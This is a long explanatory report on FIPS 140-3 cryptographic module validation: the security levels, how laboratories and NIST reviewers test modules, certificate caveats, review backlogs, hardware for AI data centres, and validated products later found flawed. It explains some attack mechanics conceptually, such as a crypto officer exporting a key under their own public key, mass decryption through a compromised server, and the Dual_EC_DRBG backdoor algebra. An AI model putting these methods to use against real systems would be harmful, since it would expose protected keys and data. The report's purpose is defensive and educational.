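| Version tracking | Tracking of the module's components and documents | Same | Automated tracking | Automated tracking |
| Software development | Annotated source code | High-level language, or a reason for using a low-level one | Same as Level 2 | Also documents what must be true before and after each component runs |
| Vendor's own tests | Tests of the module's functions | Same | Also low-level tests | Also low-level tests |
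| Delivery | Instructions for initialization | Also procedures for detecting tampering in transit | Same as Level 2 | Also authentication of the authorized operator |
| End of life | Procedures for removing secrets | Same | Procedures for secure destruction | Procedures for secure destruction |

The delivery requirements guard against an attacker who intercepts a new card and alters it before the agency uses it. At Level 4, the agency's operator must also use information from the vendor to prove that they are the authorized recipient, so someone who steals the package can't simply initialize the card as its first administrator.

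Every vendor has to document its functional tests and, if the module contains software or firmware, use automated security diagnostic tools. Schaffer adds that the vendor must list any publicly catalogued vulnerabilities associated with the module. For each vulnerability, the vendor has to show that it doesn't affect security or explain how the vendor has dealt with it. The tester checks this during validation, so the list can't include a vulnerability discovered a year later.

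FIPS 140-3 is less strict than its predecessor, FIPS 140-2, in at least one respect. It dropped the Level 4 requirement for a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the module's security rules.

### Protecting a key and controlling its use

A validated HSM may still allow its keys to be exported. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a blog post critical of how the market applies the standard, recounts how the hacking group Storm-0558 obtained a Microsoft signing key after operational failures let key material leave an isolated environment. The group used the key to forge login tokens and get into customers' email accounts. Such a theft is much harder when a key is non-exportable, so that nobody can take it out of the hardware.

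FIPS 140-3 does not require non-exportable keys at any level. The international standard has a subclause on "entry and output" of sensitive security parameters, which include keys, and the split-knowledge rules for Levels 3 and 4 cover output as well as entry. A vendor can block export, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate's level whether the vendor has done so.

Encrypting the key for export may not protect it from a dishonest crypto officer either. Suppose the agency's card lets an officer load a public key and export the record key encrypted under it. The officer could load a public key whose private key they keep at home, export the record key and decrypt it there. The card would have used only approved encryption. To prevent this, the agency needs a card that blocks such exports or limits which public keys the officer can use.

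The standard also doesn't require authorized users to be honest, which no test of a device could establish. Instead, under Schaffer's requirements, the administrator guidance must state any "assumptions regarding User behavior" on which secure operation depends. Split knowledge limits what one dishonest person can do, since nobody can rebuild the key from a single component. But it doesn't help if both administrators cooperate, or stop a clerk with legitimate access from selling the records they open.

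It is less clear whether each request to use a key must be legitimate. ISO/IEC define "compromise" to include the unauthorized use of a critical parameter as well as its disclosure, so misusing a key counts as a security failure even if the key never leaves the card. The standard mainly addresses this by controlling who may use which service. From Level 2 upward, the card must check the operator's role or identity, but it doesn't have to check why the operator wants a particular record.

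The audit events that FIPS 140-3 added for modifiable environments also focus on access. They include requests to become a crypto officer, uses of security-relevant crypto officer functions, and uses of the authentication mechanism, but not ordinary decryption by an authenticated user.

An attacker who takes over the tax agency's server can use its login to have the card decrypt records. If the card can decrypt 1,000 records a second and the agency has 10 million:

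time to decrypt every record = 10,000,000 / 1,000 = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

A Level 4 card could process all of these requests without breaking a rule, because each comes from an authenticated operator. The agency could ask the vendor to limit requests per hour or to make bulk decryption subject to a second person's approval, but no level requires either.

Keeping the key on the card still reduces the damage. If the agency notices after half an hour and disconnects the server, the attacker has 1.8 million records and can't decrypt the rest. An attacker who had copied both the key and the encrypted disks could still read the other 8.2 million.

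## How laboratories test a module and what the certificate says

The tax agency can't test its card itself, so it depends on the vendor, the laboratory and the CMVP's reviewers. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* sets out what each must do.

### What the vendor hands over

Before testing starts, the vendor must document its chosen boundary. Schaffer requires a block diagram showing the card's major components and the boundary around them. Each line between two components must be labeled with the kind of information it carries. For every processor, the vendor also lists the code it runs, the memory that holds the code, and the hardware connected to the processor.

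The tester can use this diagram to trace a key's path through the card. If a line labeled "plaintext keys" runs to the connector on the card's edge, the tester knows to ask about it. A debugging port that the vendor left off the diagram is harder to catch, because the tester first has to notice it on the board.

The security policy describes how to set up the card and run it in its approved mode, which consists of the services that the validation covers. It must also list any "vendor affirmed" methods. For these, the vendor explains in writing how the card follows the relevant standard, and the tester checks the explanation. A buyer can therefore see from the policy which methods rely on the vendor's word.

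### Testing the algorithms and the random numbers

A separate program, the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program, covers the algorithms. According to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, it compares an implementation's results with known or expected answers. This works well for a cipher because a given key and block of data have exactly one correct output, so a card that puts two bytes in the wrong order fails.

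The comparison checks only the card's output, so code that takes slightly longer whenever a key bit is 1 still passes if its output is correct. The algorithm standards also contain rules that these tests don't cover, and NIST makes the laboratory responsible for confirming that the card follows them.

Random numbers have no correct answer to compare with. The question is how hard they are to guess. Suppose the card's noise circuit produces a 1 in 60 percent of cases, and each bit is independent of the others. An attacker's best guess is always 1, so each bit is worth less than one unpredictable bit:

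unpredictability per measured bit = −log2(0.6) ≈ 0.737

measured bits needed for a 128-bit key = 128 / 0.737 ≈ 174

A card that collected only 128 measurements would have a key weaker than its length suggests.

Samples alone can't show that a source is unpredictable. If a generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a key that its maker knows, the output looks random to any practical statistical test, but the maker can predict all of it. The vendor therefore has to explain how the source works as well as supply samples. Lawlor (2025), in a talk for the testing company Lightship Security, lists an entropy description and samples among the inputs even to a Level 1 validation.

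The explanation matters most when a design combines several sources. Some chips XOR together the outputs of several ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose timing varies slightly. If the oscillators drift into step, the combined output is less unpredictable than it would be if they varied independently. NIST's reviewers had already been asking vendors to justify this use of XOR, and in April 2026 NIST added the requirement to its guidance.

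### One physical requirement, step by step

Each item in ISO/IEC 24759, the list of tests, has three parts. The assertion quotes a requirement from ISO/IEC 19790. The vendor evidence specifies what the vendor must supply, and the test evidence specifies what the tester must do. The SP 800-140 series modifies both kinds of evidence.

Schaffer requires more from the laboratory than a "yes" or "no". When the laboratory relies on the vendor's documents, it must cite and summarize them, and when it tests the module, it must describe its methods, tools and results.

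Assertion AS07.26 requires hard enclosures and coatings at Levels 3 and 4 to stay hard in heat and cold. For example, the vendor might fill the tax agency's card with epoxy and declare a temperature range of −20 °C to 70 °C.

The vendor must document how hard the epoxy is and explain why that hardness suits the card's design. The vendor must also state the temperature range in the security policy. The tester checks both documents, then verifies the epoxy's hardness at −20 °C and 70 °C. The tester might try to scratch, chip or pry the epoxy at each temperature.

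In the CMVP manual's chapter on test tools, NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security list the physical ones under the heading "Suggested Tools for Physical Testing". Because these tools are suggestions, laboratories have some freedom in what they use, which is one reason their reports have to name the tools.

Requirement AS07.26 sets no minimum hardness for the epoxy. The tester verifies that the epoxy is as hard as the vendor specified and stays that hard in the cold and the heat. The vendor supplies the argument that this is hard enough, so the laboratory mostly compares the product with the vendor's description. Other requirements cover what happens when someone forces the epoxy off.

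NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, part of an effort to automate the FIPS 140 validation program, sorts the tests into document review, source code inspection and tests that run the module. Software can, for example, compare a security policy with a template. The project leaves out physical tests, such as scraping a module's epoxy, which a person still has to do.

Laboratories can also differ in how thoroughly they run the same numbered test. NIST admits that nobody has clearly set out when and how a tester should use a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs, and that much of what is known comes from laboratories' own experience.

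### Government review

When the laboratory is satisfied, it submits its report and the module waits for a reviewer. This wait can take up most of a module's time on the CMVP's list. An Intel module spent 250 of its 341 days there waiting, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a site that tracks certification records.

After each round of reviewer comments, the laboratory consults the vendor and resubmits the whole package. If the laboratory takes more than 90 days to answer, the CMVP puts the module on hold, and it may drop a module that hasn't finished review within two years.

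The change history in Thales Trusted Cyber Technologies' *Luna T7 Cryptographic Module Security Policy* (2025) lists changes prompted by such comments during the earlier FIPS 140-2 validation of the Luna T7, an HSM. The vendor revised the document four times in response to NIST between February 17 and April 9, 2021. In the third round, it removed a reference to one revision of a standard from its list of vendor affirmed methods. In the fourth, it changed a label in a table to match the certificate.

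A document's change history can't show whether the reviewers also questioned the laboratory's tests. But a careful reader of a report could make corrections like these two without handling the device.

### A fixed list and an attacker who can choose

In conformance testing, every laboratory works from the same list of requirements, so vendors know in advance what will be tested and buyers can compare modules tested by different laboratories. When a module fails, the laboratory can identify the requirement it did not meet, so the vendor knows what to fix.

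An attacker isn't limited to the prescribed tests. Suppose the tax agency's card returns part of its memory when it receives a command with an impossible length. The attacker only needs to find that one command. A tester might find it during the functional tests, but a tester who runs every prescribed test and misses it has still done what the job requires.

Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* describes how some validated modules use U-Boot, an open-source program that starts a device, to check the signature on firmware before running it. U-Boot has to read the firmware file, work out which bytes the signature covers, calculate a hash, check the signature and decide what to run. Algorithm tests cover the hash and the signature check. The security company Binarly found flaws in the surrounding steps, where ordinary code reads a file that an attacker may have written.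 The post's author advises Binarly, so he has an interest in the subject, but the distinction between the cryptographic algorithms and the ordinary code around them doesn't depend on that.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products under ISO/IEC 15408, deals with this problem more directly. In its vulnerability analysis, evaluators look for weaknesses, devise attacks and try them. They then rate what each attack requires, including time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. The scheme converts these ratings into points, and the product must withstand attacks up to the total for the class of attacker its developer claims it can resist.

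Take two attacks on the tax agency's card. In the first, the attacker drills through the epoxy to the memory. In the second, the attacker records the card's power use. With invented points for four of the factors:

drilling = 3 for time + 5 for expertise + 4 for knowledge + 4 for equipment = 16

power recording = 2 for time + 5 for expertise + 0 for knowledge + 3 for equipment = 10

If the vendor claims the card resists attackers with up to 12 points, the power attack disproves the claim, however strong the epoxy is. Under FIPS 140-3, the same card could still be rated Level 3 overall, with "N/A" for non-invasive security.

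This method gives a buyer an estimate of the effort needed to break the product, which a FIPS 140 level doesn't. The estimate can go out of date, because an attack gets easier once someone publishes instructions or the equipment drops in price. It also depends on the evaluators thinking of the right attack. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a critical blog post, cites a flaw in Infineon's chips that went unnoticed through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. The vendor's claims also limit what the evaluators examine, much as the boundary does under FIPS 140.

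The two approaches can complement each other, and vendors use both. Sec-certs lists a Dutch Common Criteria certificate, valid until July 2027, for another Thales HSM, the Luna K7.

### Who pays the laboratory

A fixed list of attacks gives an evaluator less discretion than a free choice, so it should make it harder to favor a customer. But a laboratory that depends on the vendor for its fee and for repeat business is still under pressure to do so. Some laboratories also sell help with preparation. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* advertises a readiness assessment and support in producing the security policy, along with conformance testing. The CMVP's rules allow such help within limits, but it gives the laboratory a second source of income from the same customer.

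The CMVP supervises the laboratories. According to NIST, every tester must pass an exam of about a hundred questions and retake it every four years. Assessors visit a laboratory before it is accredited, again after the first year and then every two years, and may also visit unannounced. The CMVP may give an applicant laboratory a sample module to test and judge the laboratory's competence from its report.

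Bad work also costs a laboratory penalty points. A missing document counts for 1 point, and a serious quality error for 2 or 3. A security flaw or nonconformance that the laboratory missed, or a deliberate misrepresentation of the module, counts for 5. If a laboratory accumulates 12 points in two years, the CMVP recommends suspending its accreditation. For example:

two missed security flaws and one quality error = 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 points

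Suspension would be expensive for a laboratory because it couldn't submit new work. But at these rates, a laboratory that missed two security flaws in two years and did everything else correctly would stay two points below the threshold. The CMVP can also count only the flaws it learns about.

The government reviewers can see when two documents disagree or a result lacks a method, but they would have trouble detecting from a report that a tester had scraped the epoxy half-heartedly and written a plausible account of it. There are also few reviewers. Lawlor estimated in October 2025 that the whole program had about 15 people, and reported that it planned to do only focused reviews of some modules, such as Level 1 software.

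To challenge a validation, an outsider must write to the CMVP and identify the certificate and the specific test requirement they think the module fails. The CMVP forwards the challenge to the laboratory that tested the module, and the laboratory may involve the vendor before it replies. The laboratory therefore gives the first opinion on its own work, and the CMVP makes the final decision.

Supervision probably improves laboratories' competence more than their independence. It gives them good reasons to avoid sloppy reports, but weaker reasons to look hard for a flaw that nobody else is likely to find and that the customer would be annoyed to see reported.

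### A Level 1 library: certificate #5581

For the Go Cryptographic Module, the software library with "N/A" for physical security, NIST lists these details:

| Line | Entry | Meaning for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | FIPS 140-3 | The laboratory used the current version of the standard |
| Status | Active | The validation is in force |
| Sunset date | November 12, 2031 | The active period ends on this date |
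| Overall level | 1 | The lowest rating among the areas that apply |
| Caveat | Approved mode only, with no assurance for externally loaded SSPs | The validation has conditions |
| Exceptions | Physical security and non-invasive security "N/A" | These two areas have no rating |
| Module type | Software | There is no device to seal or open |
| Embodiment | Multi-chip standalone | The form of the computer that runs the library |
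| Approved algorithms | AES-GCM, AES-CBC and others | Each has an entry in the separate algorithm program, such as A8028 |

The caveat's first condition is that the program operates the library in approved mode. If a program calls a function outside this mode, the validation doesn't cover the result, even though the same library performed the operation. This may be common. 808bits reports that a sales engineer at a large HSM vendor estimated that over 90 percent of customers buy validated HSMs and then switch the mode off. That is one person's estimate, reported secondhand, but it shows that buying a validated product and running it as validated are separate decisions.

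The second condition concerns keys that come from elsewhere. The certificate offers "no assurance of minimum security" for them. Suppose the tax agency's own program makes a record key from the time of day, in seconds, and passes it to the library. The library encrypts the records correctly, but a thief who knows how the program works has few keys to try:

possible keys = 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400

The caveat also covers any key that the library sets up using a loaded key. If the library encrypts a new, perfectly random key under a guessable loaded key and sends it to another office, a thief who guesses the loaded key can read the new one.

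The module's name alone doesn't identify the validated version. 808bits reports that certificate #5247, an earlier one for the Go module, covers version 1.0.0, while version 1.26.0 was still in the CMVP's process in August 2026. NIST says any change that doesn't go through validation or revalidation invalidates the module. A developer who installs a newer version of the library, which is otherwise sensible, can therefore lose the validation.

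The sunset date doesn't guarantee that the library will stay secure until 2031. If someone discovers a flaw, NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security can revoke the validation, add a caveat or leave it unchanged. They can also move a certificate to the historical list early, for example when one of its algorithms loses approval. The software doesn't change on the sunset date, and an agency may decide to keep using a module on the historical list after weighing the risk.

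### A Level 3 HSM: certificate #5450

The Luna T7 Cryptographic Module is closer to the tax agency's card. ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication, reports that the module holds certificate #5450 at Level 3 under FIPS 140-3, and that Thales builds it into a plug-in card, a network device, a cloud service and a key-management product called CipherTrust Manager. The certificate is for the module, so its Level 3 rating doesn't apply to everything in CipherTrust Manager.

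The news about this certificate also shows why the version line matters. Thales Trusted Cyber Technologies told customers that it had submitted firmware 7.13.3 for validation, but ExecutiveBiz's report of the certificate highlights version 7.15.1, then unreleased, because it had passed NIST's tests for several quantum-resistant algorithms. Passing algorithm tests is only one step toward validation, so an agency that wants to run 7.15.1 has to check that the CMVP's entry for #5450 lists that version.

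The module's earlier FIPS 140-2 certificate, also Level 3, identifies specific hardware and firmware versions. sec-certs' *Luna T7 Cryptographic Module* lists two hardware part numbers and firmware 7.11.1 with boot loader 2.0.1. The vendor went back to the CMVP to add firmware 7.11.2, which looks like a tiny update, and the security policy's change history records comments from the reviewers in January 2025.

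That certificate also had a stricter caveat than the Go library's. According to NIST's *Luna T7 Cryptographic Module*, the validation applied when the owner had installed, initialized and configured the module as the security policy specified and ran it in FIPS mode. If an administrator skips a set-up step, the agency has a genuine Luna T7 with the right firmware in a configuration the laboratory never tested.

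### What a validation guarantees and what it leaves out

A validation gives a buyer these assurances:

- An accredited laboratory tested the versions named on the certificate and found that they met every applicable requirement at the stated levels.
- The algorithms with test certificates gave the expected answers. For vendor affirmed methods, the laboratory checked the vendor's explanation.
- Government reviewers accepted the laboratory's evidence at the time of the validation or the latest revalidation.
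- These findings apply to the module in its approved mode, set up as the security policy and any caveat require.

It gives no assurance about:

- any other version, including a security fix that the vendor hasn't yet taken through revalidation
- anything outside the boundary, such as the server that sends the card its commands
- areas marked "N/A"
- the strength of keys from outside the module, if the certificate has that caveat
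- attacks that the requirements don't cover, or flaws that the laboratory missed
- how the owner runs the module, including whether anyone inspects the seals and what authorized users do with their access

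## What the public record of certificates shows

The CMVP publishes its certificates and two lists of unfinished work, one of modules that laboratories are testing and one of modules under government review. Anyone can use these records to see what vendors submit and roughly how long approval takes. The records show little about failure, and nobody can calculate a pass rate from them, because a vendor and a laboratory can fix a problem before the laboratory submits its report, and a product that the vendor abandons just drops off the list.

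### How many modules, and at which levels

NIST's November 2026 figure of over 1,000 active modules is probably out of date. NIST gave the same figure in April, when it included FIPS 140-2 modules. Those modules left the active list in September, leaving only FIPS 140-3 modules, and the best available count of those is below 1,000.

That count comes from the FIPS 140-3 Corpus, built by Ryan Hurst, who writes the blog Unmitigated Risk. It combines the CMVP's certificate records with the modules' security policies and data on firmware versions, algorithms, operating environments and status changes in one searchable dataset. Hurst advises Binarly, which is more of a concern for his conclusions than for his counts, since anyone can check the counts against the CMVP's register. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) put the number of records at 854 in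 December.

These totals don't show how many modules hold each level, but individual entries give some idea. The laboratory atsec lists 521 certificates across both versions of the standard. In a copy of the list from mid-2026, the six newest are all Level 1, and three are for hardware, including a SanDisk solid-state drive and a Qualcomm encryption engine. One laboratory's latest work isn't a fair sample of the program, but it shows that a certificate for hardware doesn't necessarily mean the module resists tampering.

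HSMs are a small share of the modules now under review. NIST's *Modules In Process List* included 172 modules on November 30, 2026, and only 13 had "HSM" or "hardware security module" in their names. A few others, such as Thales's Luna K7, are also HSMs. Most of the rest are software libraries, encrypted drives and network equipment.

It is unclear whether any hardware module yet holds an overall Level 4 under FIPS 140-3. Thales's Luna T7 is Level 3, and so is Utimaco's general-purpose HSM, according to the company's announcement, *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. Two versions of IBM's 4770 HSM were under review in November, but NIST's list doesn't give the level IBM is seeking. A buyer who needs Level 4 should therefore search the register for Level 4 modules before requiring one in a contract.

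### Waiting for a certificate

The site sec-certs saves regular copies of the review list, so its entries show how long a module stays at each stage. Here are four of them:

| Module | First seen on the list | Days before review began |
|---|---|---|
| Fortinet wireless access points | May 31, 2025 | up to 183 |
| Intel network control module | June 7, 2025 | 250 |
| TuxCare GnuTLS library | September 25, 2025 | 212 |
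| NVIDIA Vera PSC module | August 21, 2026 | 26 |

Four modules are too few to establish a trend, but the queue has also shrunk, which suggests that waits have fallen. FedRAMP, the US government program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, counted 285 modules in review in July 2026. NIST had 181 at the end of November, a drop of more than a third. Only 13 of the 172 modules that NIST named were waiting for a review to begin, and nine of those had waited 33 days or less.

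The other four were drives from SK hynix, and one had been waiting 479 days, since August 8, 2025. A review can't start until the laboratory pays a fee, so a wait like this may have more to do with payment than with a shortage of reviewers.

FedRAMP also counted 614 FIPS 140-3 validations in July. If it was counting the same thing as Hurst, the CMVP's recent pace was:

new certificates per month = (854 − 614) / 5 = 48

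months of work in the November queue = 181 / 48 ≈ 3.8

This is a rough estimate. FedRAMP writes of 614 "vendors", though it probably means modules, and a vendor can have several.

Much of the remaining delay comes from the exchange of comments between the CMVP and the laboratories. In November, 52 modules were waiting for a laboratory to answer the reviewers, and 19 were waiting for the CMVP to deal with comments. According to sec-certs, the Intel module spent 40 days at the laboratory's comment stage and one day at the CMVP's. The exchange over the Fortinet access points took longer, and sec-certs recorded five comment stages between March and May 2026, alternating between the CMVP and the laboratory.

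NIST was already reporting a "significant backlog" in September 2020, just before it began to accept FIPS 140-3 submissions. In June 2024, the CMVP introduced interim validation for modules submitted before 2024. An interim certificate gets a module onto the active list sooner but lasts two years instead of five, so the vendor has to deal with the CMVP again earlier. NIST says this option has greatly sped up its processing, and expects software that handles submissions in a standard format to reduce the backlog further.

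The time a module spends in the laboratory is harder to measure. NIST describes its list of modules in testing as a marketing service for vendors, and NIST doesn't know when a laboratory will submit its report. The dates can also change. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 IUT entry* for a Google storage-encryption module gives November 30, 2023, while NIST's list of November 2026 gives February 25, 2026 for a Google module of the same name. Google may have submitted a new version or signed a new contract. Either way, someone who saw only the later date would miss more than two years of history.

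Some products have been on the market for more than a year before their encryption modules are validated. In November 2026, the CMVP was still reviewing the modules for Apple's version 26 operating systems, which Apple had released in September 2025. The modules for version 27 were already at a testing laboratory. NIST's list of modules in testing also included a Microsoft library for Windows 11 version 23H2, which was released in the second half of 2023.

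OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that many other products contain, shows how long the whole process can take. Version 3.5 came out in April 2025, and the CMVP validated its encryption module about 19 months later, in November 2026. That time includes the developers' preparation and the laboratory's work as well as the government's review.

Certifying a new module also doesn't update products that use the old one. Hurst points out that a manufacturer may have built its own copy of OpenSSL into a program. If the tax agency updates OpenSSL on its server, that program keeps using the old copy, and the agency has to wait for the manufacturer to release a new version.

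Version 3.5 mattered because it added ML-KEM, a method for establishing shared keys, and ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures. Both are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and NIST published them as standards in August 2024. Of the 854 records in the Corpus, 23 covered at least one of the two:

22 with ML-KEM + 14 with ML-DSA − 13 with both = 23 records, or 2.7 percent

Seventeen of the 23 certificates were for software and six were for HSMs. The percentage makes adoption look slower than it is, because many of the 854 modules went to a laboratory before NIST published the algorithms as standards. Six of the eight software certificates that cover ML-DSA date from November 2026. Still, more than two years after publication, an agency that must use validated modules had 23 certificates to choose from, while browsers already used post-quantum methods to establish keys.

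### A valid certificate or a fixed version

If a researcher published a flaw in the tax agency's card on March 1 and the vendor had a fix by March 20, the certificate wouldn't cover the fixed firmware until the CMVP approved it. Until then, the agency would have to choose between a validated card with a known flaw and a repaired card whose encryption NIST would treat as no protection. If approval took 341 days, as long as Intel's module spent on the review list, the agency would face this choice until late February.

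A fix should normally take less time to validate than a new module, because the CMVP's manual includes shorter routes for limited changes, including one for fixing publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. For FIPS 140-2 modules, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* lists six types of resubmission that leave the certificate's end date unchanged, so a vendor could use these to update a module but not to extend its certificate. Under FIPS 140-3, a company that wants a certificate for OpenSSL's module in its own name can reuse the existing validation if it leaves the module unchanged. Adding another tested operating environment takes a separate submission.

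Some vendors deal with the delay by having several versions in the process at once. In late November, Amazon had three entries for its key-management HSM under review and four more in laboratories.

Few vendors seem to update their certificates. In August 2026, Hurst reported on the blog Unmitigated Risk that 324 of 415 FIPS 140-3 modules, or 78 percent, had no recorded public update after their first validation. Hurst concludes that validated code stays unchanged while attackers get better at finding flaws in it.

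The 78 percent figure measures how rarely certificates change, and the code in customers' devices could be older or newer than it suggests. FIPS 140-3 certificates are fairly new, and a module that the CMVP validated in June had little time to need an update by August. Vendors may also have shipped fixes without revalidating them, and the certificate record wouldn't include those fixes. A better measure would compare modules of the same age and check whether each had a known flaw to fix.

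The incentive Hurst describes is real, though. Peter Hesse, a commenter on Unmitigated Risk, argues that vendors leave old code alone because changing it can be expensive and mean a wait of a year or more. He suggests that NIST repeat its automated algorithm tests after every fix and publish how out of date each certificate is. Repeating the tests would catch a fix that broke the encryption, but not a flaw in the code around it.

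An outsider can't tell from the documents what a device is running. Unmitigated Risk gives the example of a security policy that identifies the start-up program only as "CNN35XX-UBOOT-4.03-03". A reader can tell that this is the vendor's version of U-Boot, but would have to ask the vendor which release it started from and which later fixes it added.

The record also doesn't cover how customers configure their modules, so it can't confirm or refute one sales engineer's estimate that most HSM customers switch off the approved mode.

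The most important gap concerns break-ins. To find out whether Level 3 cards protect keys better than Level 2 cards in practice, someone would need at least the number of cards in service at each level and the number of successful thefts:

rate of theft = successful thefts per year / cards in service

The certificates don't show how many users a product has, and owners don't report stolen keys to the CMVP's register, so the public record can't be used to compare theft rates across levels. Even with both numbers, the comparison would be difficult, because organizations with more valuable keys probably buy higher-level cards and attract more skilled attackers. The belief that higher levels prevent more thefts therefore rests on plausible engineering arguments rather than measured outcomes.

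### The end of FIPS 140-2

After September 21, 2026, the CMVP moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list. Federal agencies may keep using these modules in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones. According to NIST's transition page, the CMVP also supports buying historical modules for existing systems. If one of the tax agency's FIPS 140-2 cards breaks, the agency can therefore buy the same model as a replacement, but any new payment system it builds needs a card with an active certificate.

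NIST doesn't appear to have extended the September 21, 2026 deadline. It gave the same date in September 2020 and in April 2026, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) still gave it after an update on September 23, two days after the deadline.

The change affected many products at once. NIST's figure of over 1,000 active modules in April and FedRAMP's 614 FIPS 140-3 validations in July suggest that roughly 400 or more FIPS 140-2 modules were still active in the final months. Their status changed whether or not anyone had found a flaw in them, and the change left them as hard to break into as before. Revocation is much more serious, because agencies may no longer use a revoked module.

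The two statuses are easy to confuse, partly because cloud providers have to treat historical modules as a security problem. FedRAMP gave providers with an expiring module three options:

- Switch to a module that already has a FIPS 140-3 certificate.
- Keep the historical module until its successor gets a certificate, and record this as an open vulnerability.
- Switch to the successor before it gets a certificate, and record that as an open vulnerability too.

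FedRAMP told providers that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here." Leaving the choice open is reasonable because which module is riskier depends on the product. A historical module has passed an older test and may contain old code, while its successor is newer but hasn't finished validation. An entry in a list of open vulnerabilities at least makes the provider keep track of the problem.

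### AI data-center hardware

At least one processor widely used to train and run AI models has a certificate. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announced that NVIDIA's H100 had received certificate #5446 at Level 2 under FIPS 140-3. Corsec was NVIDIA's consultant on the project, so the announcement is partly an advertisement, but the certificate number makes the claim easy to check.

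The certificate came late in the product's life. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists the H100 as in laboratory testing, with a date of February 22, 2024, and the chip was still listed in August 2025. NVIDIA had announced it in March 2022, so data centers could have been using it for years before the validation. AI companies replace their hardware quickly, so a delay like this would leave them running their newest and most valuable models on processors without a certificate.

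A Level 2 rating doesn't require the H100 to erase its keys when someone opens it. The module's name suggests that its boundary covers the whole processor, but the security policy must define the exact boundary. Even a boundary around the whole processor wouldn't give model weights the same treatment as keys, because FIPS 140 protects sensitive security parameters, and weights that a processor has decrypted for use are ordinary data under the standard.

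Other products' names suggest that the module is a single block inside a chip or server. NVIDIA's Vera PSC Cryptographic Module appears to be a security processor within Vera, the company's data-center CPU. sec-certs listed it as under review from September 16, 2026 until at least November 6. NIST didn't name it in its November 30 list but left nine entries unnamed, so the module may have been one of those or may have left the list.

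Cloud companies also submit separate blocks. NIST's list of modules in testing includes an Amazon engine that encrypts storage traffic and an Amazon module for networking. Google has five entries, including a random number generator and an engine that encrypts and compresses data. Intel has modules with some of the same names, presumably because it and Google share a design. Microsoft had an encryption library under review for a DPU, a processor that handles a server's networking and storage.

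No Google TPU (the company's own AI chip) or NVIDIA GPU newer than the H100 appears by name on either list. This doesn't prove that none has been submitted, because NIST hides some names, a module's name may not mention the chip it belongs to, and modules leave both lists once their validation is finished.

A vendor that validates one block at a time can use the same block in several chips and doesn't have to revalidate a whole processor when an unrelated part changes. But suppose an AI company keeps its weights encrypted on a drive, sends them across a network and loads them into a GPU. The drive, the network engine and the GPU might each have a certificate. If the server decrypts the weights after they leave the drive and encrypts them again for the network, they are readable in the server's memory in between, outside all three modules' boundaries. Each certificate covers only one module,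 so the company would have to compare the security policies with its own system design to find that gap.

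## Validated modules that turned out to be flawed

Certificate records don't include break-ins, so the best evidence of what validation misses comes from validated products later found to have serious flaws. Five cases are well known. In one, the flaw was in software outside the cryptographic boundary. In two, an approved function produced weak keys or predictable numbers. Another involved a kind of attack that laboratories didn't have to test for, and in the last, the flaw came from code that the product contained only because of FIPS 140.

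### USB drives that trusted a program on the computer

On December 18, 2009, the German security firm SySS published a way to read several encrypted USB drives within seconds, whatever password the owner had chosen. The manufacturers, SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston, confirmed the problem in January, according to IEEE Spectrum's *FIPS 140-2 Certified Flash Drives Have Security Flaw*. The attack did not break the drives' 256-bit hardware encryption. SanDisk said the fault was in the password-checking program that ran on the owner's computer, according to SC Media's *Flaw could allow attacker to decrypt protected USB drives*.

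The owner's computer is a poor place to check the password, because a thief will plug the drive into a different computer and can change any program on it, including the one that does the checking. If the drive unlocks whenever that program sends the unlock command, neither a long password nor a long key helps.

The affected SanDisk and Verbatim models had FIPS 140-2 certificates at Level 2. Reports differ on whether the affected Kingston models did too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* describes all the affected drives as certified at Level 2, while Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) mentions Kingston only among the uncertified models.

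In its first analysis, NIST blamed the software that authorized decryption, "rather than the cryptographic module certified by NIST," and said it would consider whether to change its process. If that is right, the laboratory tested the module correctly and the fault was outside the module's boundary. This isn't entirely satisfying, because Level 2 requires a module to authenticate its operator, and a drive that unlocks on a command from a program on the computer has at best authenticated the program. Schneier (2010), in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, attributed the problem to buyers who assume a certified product must be secure.

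Kingston recalled three product ranges, while Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates. Such an update only works if the drive also stops accepting commands from the old program, since a thief can keep a copy of it.

Vendors under Common Criteria have used the same defense. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) examined 25 updates to certified products that had known vulnerabilities. In several, the vendor argued that the vulnerability was outside the evaluated part of the product and gave its reasons in a report that isn't public.

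### Dual_EC_DRBG: a suspect algorithm on the approved list

Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator on NIST's approved list, so a module could use it and still pass validation. 808bits reports that the security company RSA made it the default in BSAFE, a validated software library.

The generator used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be multiplied by whole numbers, but working backward to find the number is impractical. In simplified form, the generator had a secret number s, published s × Q as its output, and used s × P to produce its next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = d × Q. Then:

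s × P = s × (d × Q) = d × (s × Q) = d × output

Anyone who knew d could use a piece of output to work out the generator's next secret and then predict every later number, including encryption keys. The output would look random to everyone else. Many people suspected that the US National Security Agency knew d, though nobody has proved it publicly. NIST withdrew the algorithm in 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks.

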